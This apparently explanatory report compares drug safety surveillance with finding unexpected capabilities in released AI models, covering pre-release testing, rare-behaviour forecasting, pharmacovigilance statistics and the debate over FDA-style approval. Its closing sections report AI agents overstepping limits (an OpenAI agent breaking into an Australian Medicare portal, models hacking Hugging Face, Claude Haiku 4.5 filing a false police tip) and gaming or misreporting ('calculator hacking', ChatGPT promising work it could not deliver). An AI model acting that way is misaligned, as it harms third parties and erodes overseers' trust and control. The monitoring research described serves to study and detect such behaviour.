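If all six were true of AI, it would be reasonable to release models, wait for users to report unexpected capabilities, and expect to deal with the dangerous ones in time. AI models resemble drugs fairly closely in what testing misses and who finds it. They differ much more in whether the finder reports it and how much time there is to respond.

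### What testing can cover before release

A developer can test a model far more easily than a company can test a drug. Half of ordinary new medicines in Europe had been tested on fewer than about 1,800 people before approval, while a developer can give a model a million prompts without hurting anyone. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests models with real conversations. The researchers took people's chats with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each chat off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for misbehaviour.

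The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulation predicted the direction of change 84 percent of the time. It would also have revealed a new form of cheating, "calculator hacking", before GPT-5.1 came out.

Even so, Williams and colleagues did not expect to detect a new misbehaviour that occurred in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 replies. They also badly underestimated calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Engineers can probably reduce those differences.

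Old conversations contain only what people asked of the old model, and better engineering won't change that. Few people ask a chatbot for something they think it can't do, so replaying their requests is a poor way to find an ability that nobody expected. The data also left out conversations with attached files and all use through programmers' own software, where some of the more inventive users are.

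### Exposure and recognition

Suppose a model shows some ability with probability p on each ordinary prompt, where p is one in a million. The chance of seeing the ability at least once in n prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance of seeing a rare side effect in a drug trial.

| Number of prompts | Expected appearances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
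| 1.3 million | 1.3 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

A test with 10,000 prompts would almost certainly miss an ability that appears about once in a million prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that test sets typically contain only hundreds or thousands of prompts, while widely used models answer billions a day. The public would bring out the ability about 1,000 times for every billion prompts.

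An unintended ability can appear many times before anyone notices and reports it. The earlier formula for the expected wait for a first report, T = 1/(u × p × d × r), also applies to AI models if u is the number of prompts per day and p is the chance that a prompt brings out the ability. The chances of noticing and reporting it are still d and r. With a billion prompts a day and a p of one in a million, the ability would first appear after about a minute and a half on average. If users recognised one appearance in 10,000 and reported a tenth of those, the first report would take 100 days on average, and by then the ability would have appeared about 100,000 times.

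Nobody has measured how often AI users recognise or report a new ability, so the 100 days is only an illustration. But the contrast with drugs doesn't depend on the exact figures. A rare side effect of a little-used drug may take years to occur once, whereas exposure to a popular AI model is almost immediate, and nearly all the delay comes from recognition and reporting.

This holds only for abilities that can show up in a single reply. Mythos needed days of costly computing to find its attack on HAWK, and no ordinary user would discover that ability by chance. When an ability takes that much effort to bring out, exposure again limits discovery, because few people can afford to try.

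The calculation also assumes that test prompts resemble ordinary ones. If a virologist's questions would reveal a dangerous ability once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 such questions would reveal it about ten times. A small test can therefore be very good at finding an ability the testers suspect but nearly useless for finding one they haven't thought of.

Jones and colleagues get more out of a small test by estimating how likely each prompt is to produce a dangerous answer, even if it hasn't yet done so. If prompt i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one dangerous answer from n prompts is

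$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Most of the risk usually comes from a few unusually effective prompts, so the researchers try to predict how effective the best ones will be in a much larger collection. They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, they expect a roughly straight-line relationship:

$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b$$

Here ψₙ is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, and a and b are constants. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of n.

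Researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the risk from 90,000 prompts, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. This is useful, though the public sends far more than 90,000 prompts in a day. The method also requires testers to specify the answer they are worried about, such as a recipe for chlorine gas, so it can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought of.

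### Discovery without a theory

Most of the doctors surveyed about the drugs of 1998 had reasoned from known pharmacology, but AI users have no equally mature theory of what a language model can do. Nobody could have deduced from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters that it would do better at arithmetic when it played the character of a wise wolf. One might therefore expect AI users to find less than doctors do.

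DeMonaco and his co-authors suggest that discovery in the field matters more when scientists poorly understand a drug's mechanism. This makes sense, because a poor theory also handicaps the maker's researchers. AI users can also make up for much of their lack of theory by trial and error. Trying an idea on a chatbot usually takes seconds and hurts nobody, while a doctor needs a suitable patient and has to weigh the risk.

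*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) warns that a model that seems harmless at first might turn out to be dangerous years later, as users discover new capabilities. It also calls for outside testers who search for unknown abilities, as scientists would, rather than work through an auditor's checklist. Such testers could find some of these capabilities before users do, but a few dozen testers seem unlikely to try as many different things as millions of users.

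Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, sees a deeper difference between drugs and AI. His *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) argues that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are "bounded and measurable", whereas a model can respond in unforeseeable ways to an almost unlimited range of requests. This describes AI fairly but understates how unpredictable drugs can be. Thalidomide's risks were hardly bounded when its maker started selling it, and nobody noticed aspirin's effect on heart attacks for half a century. If Lyons is right that developers can't predict what their own models will do, learning from users becomes even more important.

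### When the finder keeps quiet

In most of the AI cases described earlier, users posted their discoveries within days. Doctors mean well, but von Hippel and colleagues found that most of those who had discovered a new use for a drug made no effort to tell anyone beyond nearby colleagues. This suggests that AI users share discoveries more readily than doctors do, but the AI users had found capabilities like chess and geolocation, which were fun to share.

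Someone who wants to exploit an ability will keep quiet about it. Let f be the share of people recognising a dangerous ability who would quietly exploit it, and r the chance that anyone else who recognises it would report it. If people come across the ability at random, the chance that a report comes before the first exploitation is

$$\frac{(1-f)\,r}{(1-f)\,r+f}$$

If one in 100 people who find an ability would exploit it and a tenth of the others would report it, there is a 91 percent chance that someone reports it before anyone exploits it. If nine in ten would exploit it and the same share of the others would report it, the chance is about 1 percent. The second case is realistic for an ability that few people other than criminals would look for. For such an ability, drug misuse is a better precedent than drug repurposing. It is a discouraging precedent, because the first published report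 of abuse of the weight-loss drugs came a median of 15 years after launch.

Medicine also has people whose job is to notice problems. The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the technology industry, points out that doctors have a duty to their patients and that doctors, insurers and whistleblowers act as a second line of defence when regulators miss something. AI has no equivalent profession. The institute adds that the people AI harms are often not its users and may not know that anyone used it. A patient with a rash knows which pills she took, but the victim of a cyberattack usually can't tell which model helped the attacker, if any did.

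A competitor or business partner may have a reason to report what it finds. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) recounts that another company discovered a jailbreak for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and told American officials, who restricted the model on 12 June 2026. A company could report an unknown capability the same way, but this route is haphazard because it depended on one company having contacts in the government.

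### Products that change and disappear

Aspirin is the same molecule Bayer sold in 1899, so a doctor in 1948 could add to what others had learned about it. AI models change much faster. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), which reports on a workshop where participants often compared AI to drugs, calls the comparison useful but warns against extending it uncritically. Drugs usually have a stable composition, whereas AI systems receive updates and depend heavily on their surroundings. The paper adds that AI can still be evaluated. Pharmacologists can establish that a drug works without fully understanding how, but AI evaluators have to keep checking whether earlier results still apply.

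Models are also used for a short time. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing drug-style regulation, says they are often released and retired within 10 to 15 months. Suppose the wait for a first report averages 20 months, as in the earlier example of a drug that damages the liver. If a product is in use for only 12 months, there is about a 55 percent chance that nobody will report the effect. For a drug on sale for 20 years, the chance is negligible.

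However, an ability often carries over from one model to later ones. GPT-4o could already locate many of the photographs that made o3 famous, so people who studied o3 were also learning about its predecessor. Researchers may therefore build up knowledge about families of models, much as doctors learn about statins as a group. But a later model may have abilities that the earlier one lacked, so a developer can't assume that an old test result still holds.

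The released weights of an open-weight model stay fixed, like a drug's molecule, but people add software and further training to them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al.) proposes that developers repeat their risk assessments whenever important new information about a released model's abilities appears, including new ways of enhancing it.

### How much time there is to respond

The response to a problem can be much faster with a hosted model than with a drug. Nearly half of the drugs that regulators or companies eventually withdrew because of deaths stayed on sale everywhere for more than two years after the first reported death. The American order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the model down worldwide. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank,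 writes that the model returned after some weeks with new safeguards, which limited what it could do and passed more requests to weaker models.

According to Sexton, the government had made no systematic finding that Fable 5 was more dangerous than other models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, faced no such order. In effect, officials acted quickly on a report and largely skipped confirmation. Drug regulators also sometimes act on weak evidence, but a wrongly suspended model is easier to restore than a patient's health. Skipping confirmation is probably more defensible for AI when the suspected harm is severe and the suspension is short.

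None of this works for open-weight models. Some thalidomide was still around three years after its withdrawal, but a stock of tablets eventually runs out, whereas anyone with a model's files can keep copying them. Developers can also lose control of hosted models if someone steals or leaks them. Anderljung and colleagues warn in their paper on outside scrutiny that information about how a company trained a model may also help others build a similar one.

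A warning that a drug damages the liver helps nearly everyone who hears it, but if the warning is that a freely available model can write a particular kind of attack program, attackers can also use it to learn what to try. The remaining defence is to protect whatever the capability threatens, for example by repairing the vulnerable software before the capability becomes widely known. This takes time, and for a biological weapon there may be nothing comparable to repair.

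### Discoveries missing from the record

The record for both drugs and AI consists mostly of successes. Historians rarely write about drugs for which doctors sought a second use and found none.

A handful of well-documented cases can show that makers sometimes miss important effects and that outsiders sometimes find them, but not how often this happens or how long it usually takes. Such cases leave out failed ideas, which makes users look like more reliable discoverers than they are. They also leave out effects that nobody has noticed yet, which makes discovery look faster and more complete than it is. This second omission is the greater concern for anyone seeking reassurance about dangerous AI capabilities.

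### The case for approval before release

The FDA approves drugs before they go on sale and monitors them afterwards. People who want an "FDA for AI" usually mean approval before release, an idea that had considerable support in 2026. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was considering a formal role in vetting all new models before release, though some officials wanted only early access, without the power to block a release. Around the same time, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that advanced models might have to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug".

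*The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reported in October that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, had also called for such a system. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *"AI教父"辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton argued on a podcast that a company can't sell a new drug until it has convinced the FDA, which takes a great deal of work and roughly a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face a requirement at least as strict.

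Sexton, of the centre-left think tank Third Way, makes a more detailed proposal. He would make review mandatory for the most advanced models, continue it after release and allow officials to reverse decisions. The United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology, he writes, but AI companies submit their models to the government's testing centre voluntarily and can stop whenever they like. The centre's budget is $15 million, and he wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. He accepts that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

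Dario Amodei also wants binding rules but would copy a different regulator. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says the best comparison is to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" and takes the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as his model. Independent testers would check large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. He also complains that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulators. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to follow these rules but could afford to comply more easily than a small competitor.

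### The case against it

Lyons doubts that a government could certify a model as safe when the model's own developer can't predict its failures, and thinks a certificate would create a false sense of security. This objection is strong against any general promise of safety but weaker against Amodei's proposal, in which testers look for four specified dangers. Such a test is useful because it can show that a model is dangerous, even though a pass would prove much less.

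Lyons would rather rely on companies' reputations and on lawsuits. He points out that Anthropic found Mythos's hacking abilities itself and held the model back without a government order. But a company can restrict only the abilities it has found, and the GPT-3 cases show that a developer can test for an ability and still miss it. Lawsuits produce information about unexpected harms, but only after someone has been hurt.

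*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects mainly to delay. It notes that the FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. It cites estimates that this and similar delays caused thousands of deaths a year. The example is serious, but the essay doesn't mention thalidomide, which an FDA reviewer kept off the American market while European women were taking it. A delay would also use up more of an AI model's useful life than a drug's, since a six-month review would take half the life of a model that lasts a year.

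According to both Lyons and the essay, approval is likely to favour large companies, which can pay for lawyers and survive a late launch. The essay also argues that AI models produce speech, so requiring government permission might violate the American constitution. This objection doesn't apply to drugs, and it would remain even if the reviews were quick and accurate.

The Cato Institute (2026) likewise opposes FDA-style approval, partly because a regulator could punish companies that politicians dislike. But it thinks the government's improvised treatment of Fable 5 was in some ways worse. The FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers that Congress has defined. The June executive order had supposedly created a voluntary process, but the institute says companies had no warning that the government might use export controls against them. Sexton, who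 supports drug-style approval, also wants published reasons and protection from political interference, so the two sides agree on some safeguards.

### Copying the surveillance instead

Other writers want AI regulators to learn mainly from how drugs are monitored after approval. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating AI systems in use, calls this the right model for monitoring capabilities because it follows a product as people use it rather than as a regulator approved it. The paper recommends that a regulator collect the reports, since a company that offers an AI system may have something to hide. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) propose adapting drug-safety monitoring methods to AI in healthcare and suggest that they could be useful in other fields too.

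The history of drugs supports this part of the comparison better than it supports approval. About a third of the new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 later had a significant safety event, although all had passed the trials that critics consider too slow. A faster or looser review would presumably have left more safety problems to discover after release.

The AI Now Institute thinks the most useful lesson from the FDA is how it produces information. Drug companies must hand over large amounts of internal documents, and the agency does its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts theirs. The institute also thinks this would be hard to copy for AI, because a drug regulator can test whether a medicine works against an agreed measure, while the makers of general-purpose AI seldom make a claim specific enough to test. An AI regulator would therefore have to decide for itself which abilities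 to look for.

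## How drug safety surveillance shortens the time to detection

Drug safety monitoring, which some writers want AI regulators to copy, includes two quite different systems. Spontaneous reporting, which many governments set up in the 1960s after thalidomide, relies on doctors, patients and companies to report suspected harm. Active surveillance searches the records of ordinary care, so it can find a harm that no doctor has suspected. The two can be compared for rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004, because researchers have since searched both spontaneous reports and care records from those years.

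### How a report reaches the FDA

If a patient's liver fails a month after she starts a new drug, her doctor can report it to the FDA or the manufacturer, but usually has no legal duty to do so. The manufacturer, however, must report any event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of learning of it, under the federal rule in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*. Serious events include deaths, hospital admissions and birth defects. An event is unexpected if it is missing from the drug's label, or is more severe or specific than what the label lists. The manufacturer reports other events quarterly for the first three years after approval, then annually. It must report even if it doubts that its drug caused the event, and the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval if the manufacturer fails to keep records and report.

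A drug safety report needs at least an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a reaction (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022, *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*). Company staff decide whether the reaction is serious and unexpected, ask for missing details and submit the report electronically. The FDA's database received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011 (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*). Most come from companies, but the public sends several hundred thousand a year directly to the FDA.

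In March 2026 the FDA began moving these reports into a new system that also covers vaccines, medical devices and other products. The new system publishes reports in real time, while the old database published them quarterly. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that companies' reporting duties did not change. Outsiders can therefore see a report up to three months sooner, but the change doesn't help them detect harms that nobody reports.

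### Computing a signal

A widely used drug attracts many reports of every kind, so analysts look for an event that makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

The letters stand for numbers of reports, as in this invented example.

| | Liver failure | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
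| New drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 10,000 | d = 1,990,000 | 2,000,000 |

Liver failure makes up 2 percent of the reports for the new drug and 0.5 percent for all the others, so the ratio is 4. Under one common rule, a drug and an event count as a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. That statistic measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, and here it is about 45.

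A ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of liver failure, because the database doesn't record how many people took the drug without trouble. The 20 reports could come from 10,000 patients or 10 million, and nobody knows how many cases went unreported. The FDA warns that reports cannot establish how often a side effect occurs, and that publicity and a drug's time on the market can influence reporting.

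The ratio can also change when the risk does not. If the new drug also caused a mild rash, and patients sent in 3,000 reports of it, liver failure would account for 20 of the drug's 4,000 reports. The ratio would drop to 1 and the signal would disappear, although the number of liver failures had not changed. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) favours using (a/b) ÷ (c/d) and choosing the comparison reports as carefully as researchers choose the controls in a case-control study. The formula gives 4.06 in the original example, so it changes little by itself. The benefit comes from leaving out reports of events, like the rash, that the drug may also cause.

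A high ratio prompts experts to read the reports and check whether the event came after the drug and whether another illness or medicine could explain it. Ball and Dal Pan, who work at the FDA, write that this assessment still relies mainly on judgement, and that nobody has described the reasoning precisely enough to automate it fully. Lopez and colleagues built a system of four AI agents to help. Its final classifications matched the experts' for 79 percent of 1,562 drug-event pairs, but a person still had to turn the agents' reasoning into scores.

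### How much goes unreported

Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir published the standard review of under-reporting in 2006. It covered 37 studies from 12 countries that had identified adverse reactions by other means, such as monitoring hospital patients, and then checked how many reached a reporting system. The median under-reporting rate was 94 percent, according to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82 to 98 percent. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85 percent.

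Even dramatic reactions often go unreported. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, the skin comes off in sheets and many patients die. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4 percent of 674 cases over six years reached the national reporting programme. But staff at one Australian centre reported 72 percent of 81 severe skin reactions, which suggests that reporting can be much better where someone takes an interest.

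If 6 percent of cases reach the regulator, the earlier formula gives an average of about 17 people harmed by the time of the first report, and about 50 by the third. These numbers are probably too low for an unknown harm, because the studies mostly counted reactions that doctors already knew about or expected.

### Searching health records

The FDA created its Sentinel system in 2008 to search health records for harms. By 2016 it covered medical and pharmacy data on 178 million insurance members (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). The insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the same FDA program on them, and send back the totals. The program might count heart attacks among people who started a new painkiller and among similar people who started an old one. Because analysts know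 how many people took each drug, they can calculate rates. Maro (2012), in *Postmarket Sequential Database Surveillance of Medical Products*, treats Sentinel as a supplement to the FDA's other surveillance.

Analysts would like to repeat the count every month or quarter, but each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, run ten times as the data build up, has about a 19 percent chance of producing at least one. Sequential testing sets a stricter threshold for each test, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays at 5 percent. Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues developed such a system for vaccines in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*.

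One sequential test compares the number of cases among a drug's users, c, with the number μ that analysts would expect if the drug were harmless. When c is the larger, the test statistic is

$$\text{LLR} = c\,\ln\frac{c}{\mu} - (c-\mu)$$

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) rises as chance becomes a less plausible explanation for the extra cases. The alarm goes off when the LLR passes a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the threshold is 3.5 and a drug's users would have one heart attack a month if the drug were harmless. If the drug doubles the risk, the alarm will typically go off after about nine months, when there have been 18 heart attacks. If it raises the risk by 50%, the alarm will typically take about 32 months.

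The number of people harmed before the alarm depends on what share of the drug's users the database covers. The 18 heart attacks in the database correspond to about 180 among all users if it covers a tenth of them, and about 36 if it covers half. Adding more patients' records to an active system therefore reduces the harm as well as the delay, whereas wider sales under spontaneous reporting reduce only the delay.

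In *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, Brown and colleagues (2007) tried sequential testing on past data from nine American health plans, for drugs including rofecoxib. The method flagged four of five pairs of drugs and harms already known to be linked, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began. It flagged neither of the two pairs with no known link. That is reassuring, but two pairs are too few to show how common false alarms would be. A method that wrongly flagged three-quarters of harmless pairs would still have about a 6 percent chance of flagging neither.

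### The case of rofecoxib

Merck launched rofecoxib in May 1999, promising arthritis patients a painkiller that was gentler on the stomach. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of VIGOR, a trial in which 0.5 percent of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Because VIGOR had no placebo group, it couldn't show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The early explanation was that naproxen protected the heart.

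Rofecoxib's American label carried a warning from April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial showed that it increased heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of treatment. More than 80 million people had taken it by then. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein et al., 2026) suggests that it may have caused 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That figure comes from applying the trial's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients to everyone who used the drug. It is probably too high, since many people took rofecoxib for much shorter periods than the trial's patients.

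Spontaneous reports gave almost no warning. Patadia and colleagues searched the World Health Organization's international database and found that the first matching report of a heart attack arrived in late 2003. The statistical signal appeared in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. About 93 percent of the 2,422 reports concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported only afterwards. Heart attacks are unsurprising in elderly patients with arthritis, so doctors had little reason to suspect the painkiller until they heard about the risk in the news. Lawsuits may also have prompted some of the late reports.

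The WHO database may not have been quite as slow as this suggests. Patadia and colleagues list "acute myocardial infarction" among their search terms but not plain "myocardial infarction", which is a separate term in the coding dictionary, so they may have missed some earlier reports.

Patadia and colleagues also searched the records of about 30 million people in four European countries. By the third quarter of 2000, the quarter after rofecoxib came into use there, heart attacks were 4.5 times as frequent during rofecoxib use as at other times. The estimate later settled around 2. They did not correct it for other differences between users and non-users, so some of the excess heart attacks may have come from the illnesses that rofecoxib treated.

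Moslemzadeh and colleagues applied two methods to British general practice records. In the first, they matched 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 users who did not, then compared how many in each group were still taking the drug. This gave a clear signal after three years. The second, a case-crossover design, compared each patient's rofecoxib use in the three months before the event with their use in earlier three-month periods, and gave a signal after two years.

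Comparing patients with themselves removes the effect of fixed differences, such as sex and genetic risk. But while use of a new drug is growing, people are more likely to be taking it later than earlier, even if it is harmless. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that rising use inflates the estimate, and use presumably rose fastest in those first two years. They also cite a Danish study with a related design that uses comparison patients to correct for such trends. That design found a signal after 18 months, while an ordinary cohort study of the same records took 42 months.

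| Data and method | Time from first local use to signal |
|---|---|
| European records, users against non-users (Patadia and colleagues) | Under 6 months |
| Danish records, patients against themselves, corrected for trends | 18 months |
| British records, patients against themselves (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | 24 months |
| British records, matched patients (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | 36 months |
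| Danish records, ordinary cohort | 42 months |
| Spontaneous reports to the WHO (Patadia and colleagues) | Over 64 months, after withdrawal |

Patadia and colleagues would add six months to a year to the European search to account for obtaining the data. Even with that delay, every search of health records would have given a signal in less than the 4.2 years the FDA typically takes to reach a drug's first major safety action, though that figure includes the time to respond.

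All these researchers knew which drug and which harm to examine. A team working in 2000 would have had to watch hundreds of drugs for thousands of possible harms, and would have seen many false signals. VIGOR had already shown the problem within 13 months of the launch, but there was not enough evidence to settle what its result meant. Health records could have provided some, because they allow a comparison with people who took neither rofecoxib nor naproxen. If rofecoxib users had more heart attacks than those people, naproxen's supposed protective effect could not fully explain the VIGOR result.

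### When the user has reason to hide

Health records are a poor source of information on drug misuse because someone who takes a medicine to get high may buy it without a prescription and lie to the doctor. Federal regulations in the eCFR require companies to report harm from abuse and overdose as well as from ordinary treatment, but companies can report only the harm they learn about. Regulators therefore also use sources where people have less reason to hide their misuse.

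American poison centres take calls from the public and hospitals about overdoses, and pool their records in a national database within minutes. A frightened caller has a strong reason to say what the patient took. Surveys at addiction treatment centres ask new patients which drugs they have used and how. These patients have already admitted to a problem, but a survey with a fixed list of drugs can easily miss a new one. People on internet forums write under pseudonyms and freely exchange advice about doses, but nobody can tell how many users the posts represent or whether the posts are true.

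Loperamide (Imodium), a diarrhoea remedy, shows what each source can add. The FDA approved it in 1976 and allowed sales without a prescription from 1988. It is an opioid that barely enters the brain at normal doses, but very large doses can relieve opioid withdrawal or cause a high. Discussion of these uses on a drug forum had picked up by about 2011, and researchers at Wright State University in Ohio published a study of the posts in 2013. Most of the posts they analysed were about treating withdrawal. Some people took 70 milligrams or more a day, although the limit on the packet is 8.

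The posts revealed the practice but not its main danger, which was to the heart. In 2014 doctors in upstate New York described patients who had developed dangerous heart rhythms after abusing loperamide. Calls to poison centres about its misuse nearly doubled between 2010 and 2015. In June 2016 the FDA warned the public about serious heart problems. It had received 48 reports of them since 1976, including ten deaths, and more than half had arrived after 2010. In 2019 the agency approved smaller packages that make it harder to take dozens of tablets at once.

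About five years passed between the rise in forum posts and the FDA's warning, and another three before the packages changed. Someone assigned to read the forum in 2011 could have asked poison centres and hospitals to check the hearts of people who had taken large doses. But forums contain stories about many drugs, and most would not have been worth investigating.

### The price of an earlier alarm

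For rofecoxib, knowing how many people took the drug and how many heart attacks to expect without it would have shortened the time to detection the most. A harm that resembles ordinary illness is almost impossible to see in individual reports. Spontaneous reporting works better for rare, striking events such as toxic epidermal necrolysis, where a few reports are enough to raise suspicion, even if doctors report only 4 percent of cases.

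The 15-day reporting duty saves time only after the company has heard of a case, so it would not have brought in reports of the rofecoxib heart attacks that doctors never connected with the drug. Assigning someone to search existing records might have saved more time. European records could have provided a warning by 2001, but the network to search them did not start work until 2008.

Looking harder also produces more false alarms. When British researchers first tried the three-part rule for reporting ratios on 15 new drugs, it produced 481 signals. About 70 percent were reactions doctors already recognised, 13 percent probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17 percent, or about 80 signals, needed further investigation.

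Analysts searching health records can limit false alarms by correcting for the number of outcomes they test. *Have Current Systems of Pharmacovigilance Had Their Day?* describes a search for harms of the HPV vaccine across 6,551 diagnosis codes. Testing each code separately at the usual 5 percent level would produce about 330 false alarms even if the vaccine were harmless. The search used TreeScan, a method that corrects for this, and found only two potential signals, a skin infection and complications of the injection. The correction makes each alarm more believable, but more cases must occur before a real harm is detected.

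*Signal detection for recently approved products* describes a method that compares patients with themselves at different times. It picked up a signal for adalimumab within nine months of the drug's launch. The method found all the sudden harms in its main analysis but did less well with those that develop slowly, and the results varied with the choices the researchers made.

A regulator can get earlier alarms by lowering the threshold. In the example of the drug that doubles the risk of a heart attack, lowering it from 3.5 to 2.5 would bring the typical alarm forward from about nine months to six and a half, but would probably more than double the number of false alarms. That may be a good trade if an alarm only leads an analyst to check the records again, but it is a much worse one if every alarm becomes a public warning, because some patients will stop taking a drug they need.

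## Surveillance for dangerous capabilities in released AI models

Drug regulators have to ask insurers and health systems to search their records for signs of harm. The developer of a hosted AI model already has most of the equivalent records, because requests and replies pass through computers it controls. In principle, the developer could spot a dangerous capability the first time the model shows it, but two incidents in 2026 suggest that a company can have the evidence for weeks before anyone there reads it.

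### Two delays from 2026

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI broke into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent was researching medical spending and hacked the portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

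| Stage | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Breach on 19 June; OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Reporting | OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Confirmation | Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September | 5 days |

As far as the documents show, more than half of the 88 days passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach, although the company had a record of it all along. Its security team found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Confirmation took five days, compared with three decades for aspirin, because Services Australia's staff could test whether the flaw existed. They might have been faster if OpenAI had not written to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours. Staff began strengthening the portal's security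 while they were still checking the report. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

The second delay was almost as long. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

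These cases show how long a developer can take to notice and report what its own agents have done. Neither is strictly the discovery of a latent capability in a released model, because OpenAI's agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards, and Haiku 4.5's ability to fill in a form was no surprise. A developer should find it harder to notice a new ability among millions of customers' conversations, especially if the customer doesn't want the company to know.

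A company may also notice a problem and then respond too slowly. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Searching users' conversations

Usage analysis means searching records of what people do with a model. It is the closest thing AI has to active surveillance of drugs, and it mainly shortens the observation stage. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a version that OpenAI tried on ChatGPT conversations. The method relies on people's tendency to react when a model disappoints them, even if they don't realise what went wrong.

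AI models acting as judges first look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. They then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and quote the evidence. Finally, they group the problems by theme so that staff can see patterns across millions of conversations. In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to deliver work that it could not do in the background, while the user waited for hours.

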